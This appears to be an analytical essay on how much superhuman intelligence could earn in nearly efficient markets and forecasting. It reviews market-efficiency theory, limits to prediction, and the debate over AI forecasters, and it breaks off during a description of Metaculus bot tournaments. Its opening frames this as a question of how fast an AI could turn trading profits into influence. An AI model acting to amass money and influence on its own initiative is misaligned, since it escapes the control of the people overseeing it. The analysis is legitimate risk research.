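# How much greater intelligence pays off in nearly efficient adversarial domains

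## Efficient markets, edges and the question of returns to intelligence

Activities differ in how much a player gains by being more intelligent than the opponents. The gain is nearly total in chess, where a program such as Stockfish beats even the best human players in almost every game. There is no gain on a fairly priced coin flip, because a dollar bet at even odds makes an average profit of zero however carefully the bettor thinks about the coin. Betting markets, securities trading and forecasting tournaments lie somewhere between. Their outcomes are partly predictable, but many able people are already trying to predict them, so a newcomer gains only from what the others have missed.

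Economists call a market efficient when its prices already reflect the information traders could use. In a nearly efficient market, prices reflect most of that information, so few traders can beat the market after costs. Such markets are also adversarial domains, where one player's gain comes largely at the expense of others, who adapt. How much a superhuman AI could earn in these markets is an open question. The answer affects how fast it could use its ability to make money, and use that money to gain influence.

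Silver (2025), in *Quantifying Skill and Chance*, tried to place games on a single scale from luck to skill, using the index (K − L)/(K + L). K is how much a player gains by playing perfectly instead of at random, against an opponent who moves at random. L is how far the expected result would swing if every chance event went the player's way rather than the opponent's. A coin toss scores −1, backgammon 0, poker about 0.33 and chess +1, though Silver treats the figures for games with hidden information, including poker, as rough. Tic-tac-toe also scores +1, although two competent players always draw. The index assumes a random opponent. Against real opponents, extra intelligence helps only if they play below the skill ceiling, the best performance possible in the game.

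### Prices as probabilities

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays one dollar if a certain candidate wins an election, and nothing otherwise. A buyer who gives the candidate a 60% chance expects to break even on average. People who think the chance is higher have a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, and people who think it is lower have a reason to sell, which pushes it down. The price settles where the two sides balance, so observers read it as a probability of about 60%. This is only approximate because fees, forgone interest and traders' dislike of risk shift the price a little.

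A trader's edge is the difference between a correct estimate of what a bet is worth and the price paid for it. If the candidate's chance is really 70% and a trader knows it, the edge on the 60-cent contract is 10 cents. The trader gains 40 cents seven times in ten and loses 60 cents three times in ten, for an average gain of 10 cents. If the chance is really 60%, a trader who believes it is 70% has no edge and loses money on average after fees.

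Edges far smaller than this can still be profitable if a trader can repeat them often enough. In an Econlib review of Gregory Zuckerman's history of the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies, Arnold Kling writes that some of the firm's statisticians described bets that worked between 50% and 51% of the time after costs. Someone who wins 50.5% of one-dollar bets at even odds has an expected gain of one dollar after a hundred bets, but luck typically moves the total by ten dollars either way. After a million independent bets, the expected gain is $10,000 and the typical swing is only $1,000. Kling leaves open whether Renaissance was just lucky. If thousands of people each flip a coin ten times, a few will get ten heads, and among thousands of funds a few will likewise have long winning streaks by chance. Luck is a better explanation for a fund with ten good years than for one whose record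 consists of an enormous number of separate trades.

### Who pays the winner

In the election market, the buyer puts in 60 cents, someone on the other side puts in 40, and one of them collects the dollar. Their gains and losses sum to zero before the exchange's fee and to less than zero after it. Shareholders can all gain at once, because companies earn profits. But Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, showed that investors' gains and losses relative to the market also sum to zero before costs and to less than zero after them.

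Sharpe's argument is arithmetic. Passive investors hold every security in proportion to its market value, and active investors are everyone else. The market's return is the weighted average of what the two groups earn. Passive investors earn exactly the market return before costs, so the average active dollar must earn it too. If the market returns 8% in a year and half of the active money makes 10%, the other half must make 6%. Active investors also pay more for research and trading, so after costs the average active dollar earns less than the average passive one. A particular manager can still win year after year, but the winners must hold a minority of the active money.

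The equality is not exact. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objected that even passive investors must trade regularly, because companies issue and buy back shares and indexes change their membership. That gives active investors some room to profit, though still at passive investors' expense.

A skilled trader's profit often comes from people who trade badly. In *Why Active Investing Is a Negative Sum Game*, published by the fund company Dimensional, the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French argue that if skilled managers do find more opportunities among small stocks, as is commonly believed, it is because the unskilled active investors in those stocks are worse. Other traders lose knowingly. An index fund that must buy today, or a farmer who wants to fix a price before the harvest, gives up a little money to whoever takes the other side. Economists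 call people who trade for reasons unrelated to an asset's value noise traders. An intelligent trader's income depends on how many of them there are and how much they are willing to lose.

### The efficient market hypothesis

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, gave the standard definition of an efficient market as one in which prices always "fully reflect" available information. Competition among traders brings this about. If a signal implies that a share is worth more than its price, traders who see the signal buy the share. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that they bid the price up until it reflects all the information in the signal.

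The hypothesis comes in three forms, which differ in what information prices reflect. In the weak form, prices reflect all past prices, so nobody can profit by studying charts. The semi-strong form extends this to all public information, including company accounts and news, so nobody can profit by studying businesses either. In the strong form, prices also reflect private information, so even insiders have no advantage.

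Fama noted that "fully reflect" is too vague to test. The usual solution is to define an abnormal return, AR, as the actual return minus a normal return that compensates for risk. The market is then efficient with respect to information I if E(AR | I) = 0, meaning that the expected abnormal return given that information is zero. The actual abnormal return may still be large in either direction. The 60-cent contract ends at zero or at a dollar, and in either case its price may have been efficient, because nobody could tell beforehand whether it would turn out too high or too low.

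Any such test needs a model of normal returns. If a strategy seems to beat the market, the market may be inefficient, or the model may have missed a risk that the strategy's returns fairly compensate. Fama recognised this weakness, and Franzoni (2026) calls it permanent in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis*, a set of university lecture notes. Fama judged in 1970 that the evidence supported the weak and semi-strong forms of the hypothesis, and that there was only a little evidence against the strong form. But he called the hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true. Research costs money, so some mispricing has to remain to pay for it.

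### Efficient for whom

Fama wrote that disagreement among investors does not make a market inefficient unless some of them consistently make better evaluations of the available information than those implicit in prices. In 2004, Allan Timmermann and Clive Granger turned this into a definition, which *Pricing and Valuation under the Real-World Measure* (2013) quotes. They define a market as efficient relative to a set of information, a set of forecasting models and a set of techniques for choosing among the models. A market that is efficient relative to one set of models may therefore be inefficient relative to a better set, even with the same public information.

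Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, call a market efficient with respect to a given amount of a resource, such as memory, if no strategy limited to that amount can profit. For example, a price might move up or down by one each day, in cycles of three days. The first two moves are fair coin flips, and the third is up if the first two matched and down if they differed. A trader who remembers only yesterday's move cannot profit, because today's is equally likely to go either way. A trader who remembers two days can predict every third move with certainty. Hasanhodzic and colleagues prove that for any length of memory, there is a market that a trader with that much memory cannot beat but a trader who remembers one more day can. They also describe a market of independent coin flips, which no amount of memory can beat and which a trader with a short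 memory cannot tell apart from the first kind.

In the model, traders with short memories also move prices when they trade, and in some markets their trades create new patterns that a trader with a longer memory can exploit.

Weinberger (2026), in *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, reaches a similar view by considering computing power. Data that look random to a simple type of machine can be intelligible to a more powerful one, so Weinberger asks whether a market appears efficient to a participant with given computing abilities. Extracting more meaning also takes longer, which is a disadvantage against fast rivals. Weinberger nevertheless concludes that markets are normally efficient in this sense.

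*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies the same idea to chess. The champion Magnus Carlsen's moves are efficient relative to an ordinary player, who cannot find better ones, but not relative to the chess engine Stockfish, which can.

The long record of fund managers failing to beat the market is therefore evidence about those managers and the methods they had. *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes an experiment by Ed deHaan of Stanford and colleagues that shows how much the methods can matter. They trained a model on market data from 1980 to 1990, using 170 variables that any manager could have looked up. The model then adjusted the past portfolios of about 3,300 US mutual funds once a quarter from 1990 to 2020, keeping each fund's level of risk.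 The human managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The model's changes added $17.1 million, and it did better than 93% of the managers. It relied mostly on simple variables such as company size and trading volume, and its advantage came from how it combined them.

That is good evidence that past prices did not fully reflect public information. It is much weaker evidence of what AI would earn today, because the experiment applied a modern tool to a period when no rival had one. Suzie Noh, one of the researchers, said that much of the advantage would vanish if every investor used it. Barucca and Morone (2025), in *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency*, expect that as capable models become cheap, prices across the market will reflect more information and traders with weaker methods will find it harder to profit.

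The use of AI in investing may still have room to grow. Funds that openly described using AI techniques held only about 1.2% to 1.4% of hedge fund assets from 2022 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The figure leaves out funds that use AI without advertising it. The record of human investors is also some evidence about AI's prospects, since decades of work by well-paid people with computers have presumably removed the easiest pricing mistakes.

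### Measuring skill

A high return can come from skill, from luck or from taking risk in a good year. Investors use two measures to separate these as far as they can. Beta measures exposure to the market. A fund with a beta of 1.2 tends to move 1.2% when the market moves 1%. Alpha is the return left over after subtracting what that exposure would have earned. Suppose cash earns 3% in a year, the market returns 9%, and a fund with a beta of 1.2 returns 12%. The market beat cash by 6 points, so exposure alone would have put the fund 7.2 points ahead of cash. The fund finished 9 points ahead, so its alpha is 1.8 points.

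Researchers also subtract the return to well-known styles, such as buying small companies or recent winners, and their choice of styles can determine whether managers appear to outperform. Franzoni recounts that a 1989 study by Richard Ippolito found that managers beat their benchmark by 0.83%, but the advantage disappeared once researchers adjusted for the companies' size and book-to-price ratio.

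Forecasting tournaments score people on the probabilities they assign instead of the money they make. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Another gives half of the events an 80% chance and the rest a 20% chance, and 40 of the first group and 10 of the second happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and their forecasts are far more useful.

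The Brier score measures the difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the more informative one averages 0.16.

A forecaster with a good Brier score has an edge only if their forecasts are more accurate than market prices. If prices on those 100 events were already 80 and 20 cents, the better forecaster could not expect to profit by trading.

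### What decides the payoff

What a more intelligent trader can earn depends on how much of the outcome is predictable, how much of that predictability rivals aren't already using, how much money can be traded on an edge, and how long the edge lasts. These factors roughly multiply, so if any one of them is close to zero, a large advantage in the others earns little.

Predictability ultimately limits the returns to intelligence. With only the information available beforehand, some forecasting error would remain however skilled the forecaster. If 60% is the best possible estimate of the candidate's chances, a superhuman forecaster will also estimate 60% and will have no reason to buy at 60 cents.

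Within that limit, traders can profit only from what their rivals have overlooked. *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market*, an article in the finance newsletter Capital Gains, observes that a trading signal usually points to a mistake by some other participant. It also contrasts market data with the text that language models learn from. People who answer a question online are mostly trying to communicate, while traders have a strong incentive to hide what they know. Skill learned from text may therefore carry over poorly to market data.

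A real edge can also earn little money. A trader's own orders move the price against them, an effect called price impact. A strategy's capacity is the amount of money it can use before price impact eliminates the profit. Suppose the election contract climbs steadily from 60 to 70 cents as the trader who knows the true chance buys 5,000 of them. The average edge is then 5 cents per contract, so the expected profit is $250, and having more money to spend would not increase it.

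Finally, a strategy's profit declines as rivals discover it or prices adjust faster, which is called alpha decay. Crowding, in which many traders hold the same positions for the same reasons, also lowers what each of them makes. Capital Gains gives the example of a trader who could use a signal aggressively, earning $1 million a year with a 50% yearly chance that someone copies it, or gently, earning $500,000 a year with a 20% chance. If copying ends the profit, aggressive use lasts two years on average and brings in $2 million. Gentle use lasts five years and brings in $2.5 million, so the trader does better by leaving part of the edge unused.

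## How predictable events are, and how near people are to the limit

A superhuman forecaster's advantage over people depends on how predictable events are and how much of that predictability people already use. Both are hard to observe. When good forecasters get an election wrong, the race may have been close to a coin flip, or they may have missed something a better forecaster would have noticed. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by studying football games, films, social media posts and children's school grades. Their results bear on a dispute over whether AI forecasters will level off near the best humans or go far beyond them.

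### Noise, structure and complexity

Computational mechanics, which studies the structure of unpredictable processes, makes the distinction exact. It measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty, while a flip of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. Let Y be the outcome to predict, such as the winner of an election, and let X be everything a forecaster can observe beforehand. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y for someone who knows nothing about X.

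The irreducible uncertainty, h = H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains after perfect use of X. The predictable information, E = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the uncertainty that perfect use of X removes. The forecasting complexity, C, measures how elaborate a model has to be to remove that uncertainty. Many different observations imply the same probabilities for Y, so a forecaster can treat them as one group. C is the average number of bits needed to record which group the observation belongs to.

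Suppose someone flips 100 fair coins, then makes a biased coin whose chance of heads equals the share of heads among the 100. The task is to predict a flip of the biased coin. Its chance of heads is usually between 45% and 55%, so a forecaster who counts perfectly still faces about 0.993 bits of uncertainty out of a possible one. Counting therefore removes only about 0.007 bits of uncertainty, which is E. Keeping track of the exact number of heads takes about 4.4 bits, which is C. The ratio E/C is roughly 0.0017.

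In the previous section's market with three-day cycles, the first two moves determine the third. A trader predicting the next day's move only needs to know whether it is certain to be up, certain to be down, or a coin flip. C is about 1.25 bits and E averages a third of a bit per day, so the ratio is about 0.27, roughly 160 times as high as for the coins.

If greater intelligence means being able to build and use a more complex model, E/C is the average return on that ability. When the ratio is low, even a far more complex model improves forecasts only slightly. When it is high, added complexity helps more, but a superhuman forecaster gains an advantage over people only if C is also beyond what people can manage. Anyone who can remember two days of prices can predict the three-day market as well as possible. Chess has no chance events and is too complex for any human to play perfectly, so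 Stockfish's extra ability gives it an advantage over people.

The ratio is an average, and the first bits of complexity often add more predictive information than later ones. In the coin example, a forecaster who notes only whether there were at least 50 heads uses about one bit and gets nearly two thirds of the predictable information. Keeping the exact count takes another 3.4 bits and adds the rest. C also leaves out the work of discovering the right model, which can be very hard even when the rule is short and easy to apply, as with a secret code.

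Nobody can directly calculate how predictable elections or share prices are, or how near people are to the limit, because that would require the best possible forecast. But researchers can observe how quickly accuracy stops improving as forecasts get more sophisticated.

### How much markets add to simple models

Sports betting offers thousands of similar events and strong incentives to predict them well. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting markets with polls and very simple statistical models. Its data on American professional football covered 7,152 games from 1978 to 2008. The baseline model gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, regardless of the teams, because home teams had won 58% of the time.

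A slightly better model added the two teams' recent records. It put the home team's chance of winning at 0.58 + (A − B)/2, where A is the share of its last 16 games that the home team had won and B is the same share for the visitors. If the home team had won ten of its last 16 and the visitors six, the home team's chance was about 70%. The model used no other information about the game, such as injuries or weather.

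Goel and colleagues scored each method by its root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. For probabilities, this is the square root of the Brier score. In predicting the final point difference between the teams, the markets had an RMSE of 13.3 points, compared with 13.4 for the average guess of players in an online prediction contest, 13.7 for the win-loss model and 14.5 for the baseline. The markets' error was therefore only 3% lower than that of the win-loss model, a formula that anyone could work out from the league table.

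The same figures can make the market look better when measured as improvements on the baseline. The win-loss model removes about 11% of the baseline's squared error and the market removes about 16%, roughly one and a half times as much. But about 84% of the squared error remains even in the market's forecasts.

The result was similar in baseball. Over 19,633 games, the market and the win-loss model both predicted the winner with an RMSE of 0.49, barely better than the 0.50 from always giving each team a 50% chance.

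Sports might be a special case, so Goel and colleagues also looked at the opening-weekend revenues of 97 films. They compared the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a prediction market that uses play money, with a model that used only how many screens a film opened on and how many people had searched for it on the web. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale because revenues ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions. The market's RMSE was 0.65 and the model's was 0.69, a gap of 6%. This means the market was typically off by a factor of about 1.92 and the model by a factor of about 1.99.

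The gap between simple models and markets is small for both films and football, but for opposite reasons. A baseline that predicted the same revenue for every film had an RMSE of 1.90, so the two-variable model removed about 87% of the squared error and the market about 88%. Most of the variation in films' opening revenue is therefore predictable, and two variables capture nearly all of the predictable part. In football, nobody can predict much of the variation in results. A superhuman forecaster would struggle to do much better in either domain, unless the remaining error contains a complex pattern that both the markets and the models miss.

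Football may be unusually hard to predict because the league tries to keep its teams evenly matched, for instance with salary caps that stop rich teams from hiring all the best players. To address this, Goel and colleagues repeated the comparison using only games between a team that had won at least nine of its last 16 and one that had lost at least nine. These games made up 37% of the data. The baseline model, which ignored the difference between the teams, had its error rise to 15.1 points. The two betting markets had errors of 13.0 and 13.2, and the win-loss model 13.5. Knowing which team was better mattered more in these games, but the markets' errors were still only 2% to 4% smaller than the win-loss model's.

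The study shows steeply diminishing returns, which Goel and colleagues took as a sign that prediction may face severe limits. But the study cannot show where the limit is, because methods that use similar information may all miss the same things. The researchers tried and failed to improve on the football market's predictions by correcting for which teams were playing, but that rules out only simple mistakes in the market's predictions.

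A small gap in accuracy can still produce a large gap in earnings. Goel (2010), in a blog summary also titled *Prediction Without Markets*, compared the obsession with which method is best to an Olympic sprint in which 340 milliseconds separated Usain Bolt from the eighth-place runner. Policy planners can reasonably ignore such a small difference, but bettors can't, because the slightly better forecaster takes money from the slightly worse one. The paper itself acknowledges that small differences can add up to large gains in the Las Vegas betting markets and in high-frequency trading.

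### Attempts to measure the limit

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to find out how much of the error in a social prediction is unavoidable. They predicted how many times people would share a link on Twitter, using only what was observable before the sharing began. Their data covered 852 million tweets by 51 million users in February 2015. They scored models by R², the fraction of the variation in outcomes that a model explains, which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction.

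They treat success as a mixture of skill, meaning any stable quality of the link or the person posting it, and luck, meaning everything else. A forecaster who knew the skill exactly still could not predict the luck, so the highest possible R² is one minus luck's share of the variation in success. If luck accounts for 40% of that variation, no forecaster can exceed an R² of 0.60.

Martin and colleagues' best model explained 48% of the variation in how much posts were shared. How much a user's earlier posts had been shared on average predicted this almost as well as all the other information combined. The researchers concluded that much of the remaining variation was probably random, though they could not rule out that better data or a cleverer model would explain more of it.

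They therefore built a simulated network of seven million people, in which they knew everything except how chance would turn out. Each person who shared a link passed it on to each neighbour with a fixed probability, and the researchers ran eight billion cascades. When every link was equally contagious, a forecaster who knew that contagiousness and the starting person could reach an R² of at most 0.93. When contagiousness varied by 15% between links, the maximum fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each link's exact contagiousness. This is probably because more contagious links set off larger cascades, whose sizes vary more.

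Imperfect knowledge reduced accuracy further. In a version of the model where all links were equally contagious, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in the forecaster's estimate of contagiousness grew from 20% to 30%. A better forecaster could reduce this loss by making better estimates, but no amount of intelligence would remove the error due to chance in the spreading itself. Because the model of contagion is simplified, these results show that the limit on accuracy can be low, but they don't establish the limit for real social networks.

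The limit on accuracy also depends on when the forecast is made. Forecasters who watch the first few hours of a link's sharing do much better than those who must predict before it starts, because links that are already popular tend to become more so. A prediction market stays open as events unfold, so a trader who can't predict an outcome a year ahead may still predict it a week ahead, and profit if rivals are slower to interpret the early signs.

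Life outcomes have proved harder to predict than sharing on Twitter. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for families in a long-running American study. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The best R² for school grades at age 15 was 0.19, although the teams had 12,942 pieces of information collected by the time the children were nine.

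For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They divide a prediction's expected squared error into irreducible error and learning error. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the squared gap between a model's prediction and the true average outcome for such people. A more intelligent forecaster working from the same data can reduce only the learning error.

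The interviews turned up many events that the data could not have contained. One boy, Charles, usually attended online school from the family dining room, where his parents could see him. During the term that counted for the study, he attended from the basement and played video games. No analysis of his first nine years, however brilliant, would have shown that he would move there. The best algorithm had predicted an average grade of 3.15 on a four-point scale, and he got 1.75.

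An R² of 0.19 is not the ceiling either, because the models were trained on only 2,121 children, far too few to work out how thousands of characteristics combine. Even if each characteristic had only two possible values, there would be more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. Learning error may therefore have been large, but we can't tell how large from the final score. Measuring more characteristics would reduce irreducible error but could raise learning error, unless the researchers also studied many more children or already knew which combinations mattered.

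More recent work has again found little predictability. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), millions of models performed poorly across hundreds of life outcomes. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports similar results, even with a detailed survey and official records on a whole population.

### What counts as irreducible

Every such limit depends on the information used. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling an outcome unpredictable when researchers have shown only that they cannot predict it from a particular dataset. They distinguish randomness that no discovery could remove from three kinds of error that further work could reduce: poor measurement of the outcome, missing or badly measured predictors, and a model that combines the predictors wrongly. Researchers never observe the randomness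 separately from these errors, so they cannot know how close their predictions are to the best possible.

A new source of information can raise an apparent limit on prediction. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a recent paper, used essays written in childhood by people born in Britain in 1958. Language models given the essays predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The essays had existed for decades, but earlier methods could extract less from them. This kind of improvement matters to traders because an AI that can read every company filing, court document and local newspaper effectively has more information than its rivals, even if all of it is public.

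Yan and Rahal argue that a record of failed predictions cannot establish a permanent limit on predictability. This does not imply that the true limit is high. They accept that some outcomes may be genuinely random and some data impossible to collect, and they note that it is easier to predict how someone will vote in the next election than how they will vote three elections from now.

In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, gives two reasons to expect a low limit on how well anyone can predict international affairs: the necessary data are often missing or falsified, and history is a poor guide to unprecedented events. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States went 38 days without flying spy planes over Cuba. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, reasoning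 that it had never done such a thing before.

People also react to predictions. A government that expects an attack may prevent it, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. Brenner therefore expects political forecasting to remain less accurate than weather forecasting. These are good reasons to doubt that any forecaster could come close to certainty. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that an AI could beat people, since human analysts face the same missing data and made the mistake about Cuba themselves.

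### The dispute over AI forecasters

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess is a misleading guide to what AI will do elsewhere. They think that in many important areas, irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the limit. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools.

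Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction needs sharpening, because they have not decided how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. Suppose a team gives certain events a 90% chance, but they happen only 80% of the time. An AI that understood politics no better than the team could beat it by correcting that error, and it is unclear whether Narayanan and Kapoor would count this as a meaningful advantage.

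In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander called their prediction a great test case for their wider view of AI. Daniel Reeves, one of the researchers behind the football study, replied in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026). Reeves compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather, where a few simple facts give a better forecast than guessing, but even very detailed research adds little more. He expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting in the next couple of years, but allows that an actual superintelligence might be different.

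Reeves disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view. He expects AI to become far better than people at most things. He regards forecasting as an exception, so he thinks a plateau there would be weak evidence about AI's power in general.

Better data and computing have made short-range weather forecasts very accurate, but a detailed forecast for a particular day next month is barely possible. If politics resembles weather, a superhuman forecaster might predict near events much better than people do, and distant events only a little better.

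Alexander answered in August with *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). He gives about a 70% chance that AI will go well beyond top human forecasters, and a 30% chance that it will plateau at or slightly above their level. His main objection to Reeves's evidence is that people design sports to be unpredictable, because nobody would watch a contest that the tallest player always won. Leagues equalise the teams' talent, and both sides play by the same rules on a symmetrical field.

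He also points out that a 3% improvement looks small only because it is a fraction of a very large error. Adding the teams' records to the baseline model cut the error by 0.8 points, and going from that model to the market cut it by another 0.4. The market's improvement was thus half as large as the improvement from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.)

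Alexander compares Brier scores to show that geopolitics is more predictable than sports. Betting markets in the football study scored about 0.04 better than someone who answered 50% to every question. On Metaculus, a forecasting website whose questions are mostly about world events, professional forecasters scored 0.13 better than that baseline, so they removed about three times as much uncertainty as the sports markets did.

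This is good evidence that the ceiling for football does not apply to geopolitics, but not that forecasters could do much better than the professionals. Many geopolitical questions are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, and anyone who answers 1% instead of 50% improves their Brier score by nearly 0.25 without special skill. A superhuman forecaster can have little advantage even in a highly predictable domain, as with films.

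Alexander's more promising example is a question such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. A forecaster who fully understood both AI and economics might be almost certain of the answer. In the terms of computational mechanics, E and C would both be large, and the irreducible uncertainty would be small. People would do badly because the model needed to predict the answer is too complex for them. Nobody knows how many questions are like this, and a market on one of them might take decades to pay out.

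Results so far do not settle which of the three positions is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) puts AI level with elite human forecasters on one benchmark, which is consistent with all three positions because they differ about what happens next.

### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander tries to estimate the ceiling using three comparisons he calls anchors. On his scale, which is based on Metaculus scores, guessing 50% on everything scores −20, the 2023 model GPT-4 scores 0, professional superforecasters score about 35, and perfect foresight scores about 100. He puts Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, at 40 to 50. He warns that many of these figures are rough and that he relied on AI for some of the calculations.

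The first anchor supposes that the best possible AI would improve on the best humans by as much as betting markets improved on simple models in the football and film study, which gives a score of 56. This is the most cautious of the three anchors, but there is no particular reason why the two improvements should be equal. The AI's improvement should be smaller if returns to sophistication diminish, but it could be larger if world events contain more complex patterns than football does.

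For the second anchor, Alexander supposes that AI would beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary superforecasters. With Samotsvety at 50 and ordinary superforecasters at 35, AI would score 65. But the 50 comes from a record that Samotsvety publishes partly to advertise itself, and a reviewer told Alexander that 40 was more realistic under ordinary conditions. With 40, the gap would be only five points and the anchor would fall to 45, which is below the top of the range that Alexander gives for Samotsvety itself.

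The third comes from chess. In 1997, when a computer first beat the world champion, a one-pawn handicap would have restored the human lead. Computers can now give top players a head start of about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three because the number may still be rising. He estimates that three pawns are worth about three times the gap between a world champion and an average grandmaster, and he treats that gap as equal to the one between Samotsvety and the professionals. This gives him a score of about 85. The arithmetic is loose, since adding three gaps of 15 points to 50 would give 95. With Samotsvety at 40, the same method would give 55.

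Some of Alexander's early readers objected that chess suits AI unusually well because a program can play millions of games against itself. He replied that he was using chess only to estimate how far top humans fall short of perfect play. That answers the objection about training, but chess also differs from forecasting in a more basic way, because it has no irreducible uncertainty. A better player could avoid any mistake a human makes in chess, whereas an unknown share of forecasting error is unavoidable, and we can't estimate that share from chess.

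The second and third anchors therefore depend heavily on how good one team of forecasters really is. The first also starts from the best human score, so it would presumably fall too if that score were lower. The anchors are mainly useful for working out what a given level of superhuman skill would mean in a market.

### What a better forecast looks like at a price of 50%

Alexander imagines a prediction market that stands at 50% on an event that will happen. He estimates that the best possible AI would give the event an average chance of 54% under the first anchor, 56% under the second and 62% under the third. Even these small shifts in the average imply large disagreements with the market, because an AI that knows more than the market, but cannot see the future, will sometimes put the chance below 50%, and the averages include those cases.

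Suppose the market gives a 50% chance to each of 200 events, while a calibrated AI gives 64% to 100 of them and 36% to the other 100. Because the AI is calibrated, 64 events in the first group happen and 36 in the second. Its average forecast for those 100 events is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. So although the AI disagreed with the market by 14 points on every event, its average forecast for the events that happened was only four points above the market's.

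In general, let the AI answer 0.5 + d or 0.5 − d equally often. Of the events that happen, a share 0.5 + d had the higher forecast and a share 0.5 − d had the lower one. The average forecast on events that happen is therefore

(0.5 + d)² + (0.5 − d)² = 0.5 + 2d².

An average of 54% requires 2d² = 0.04, so d is about 0.14. The same calculation for the other anchors gives the following results.

| Anchor | Alexander's score | Average forecast on events that happen | Typical disagreement with the market |
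|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model to betting market | 56 | 54% | 14 points |
| Professionals to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 17 points |
| Chess | 85 | 62% | 24 points |

The football and film figures can be used to check the first row. Always answering 50% gives an RMSE of 0.5. An AI whose answers differ from 50% by d in either direction has an average squared error of 0.25 − d². Cutting the RMSE by 3% therefore requires differences of about 12 points, and cutting it by 6% requires about 17 points. The corresponding averages are 53% and 56%, on either side of Alexander's 54%.

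The gain is smaller when the market price is already high. If the AI's forecasts differ from a price p by d, equally often in either direction, its average forecast on events that happen is p + d²/p. With a price of 90% and a difference of five points, that average is only about 90.3%.

Alexander says the best possible AI would improve the accuracy of prediction markets by 4 to 12 percentage points. If his anchors are right, individual prices would have to move much further than that. Even on the most cautious anchor, a typical 50-cent contract would really be worth about 64 or 36 cents, and a trader who knew which would have an edge of 14 cents. That is a lot to assume about markets in which skilled people already compete.

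It becomes easier to believe if the disagreements are uneven, since the formula depends on the average of d². An AI could agree with the market on nine questions out of ten and give a 95% or 5% chance on the tenth, and its average probability for events that happen would still be about 54%. This might happen if the AI occasionally found a decisive fact everyone else had missed. Its average edge across all the questions would then be 4.5 cents instead of 14, so two AIs with the same improvement in accuracy could have very different chances to profit.

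Nobody can tell from a market's own record whether it makes errors of this size. In the 200-question example, exactly half of the events priced at 50% happened, so the market was perfectly calibrated even though every price was 14 points from the AI's better estimate.

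## AI forecasters against human experts and against market prices

Claims that AI forecasts as well as the best people usually rest on contests in which both answer the same questions. Matching experts in these contests doesn't show that an AI could profit by trading, because a trader profits only by being more accurate than the public market price. If a contract trades at 60 cents and both the AI and the experts think it is worth 60 cents, the AI has no reason to trade. It might also have matched the experts by copying the market price.

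By late 2026, AI systems had roughly matched top human forecasters. There was much weaker evidence that any of them improved on market prices.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

The cleanest comparison with people comes from Metaculus. Since 2024 it has run tournaments for bots that use language models to research and answer questions. It also pays a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, to answer some of the same questions. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and what petrol would cost in the United States in April.

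Metaculus gives the professionals three days per question and lets them see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots get an hour and a half and cannot see what the professionals think. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals did not answer. Picking the ten best on the questions both groups answered would favour bots that had been lucky on those questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

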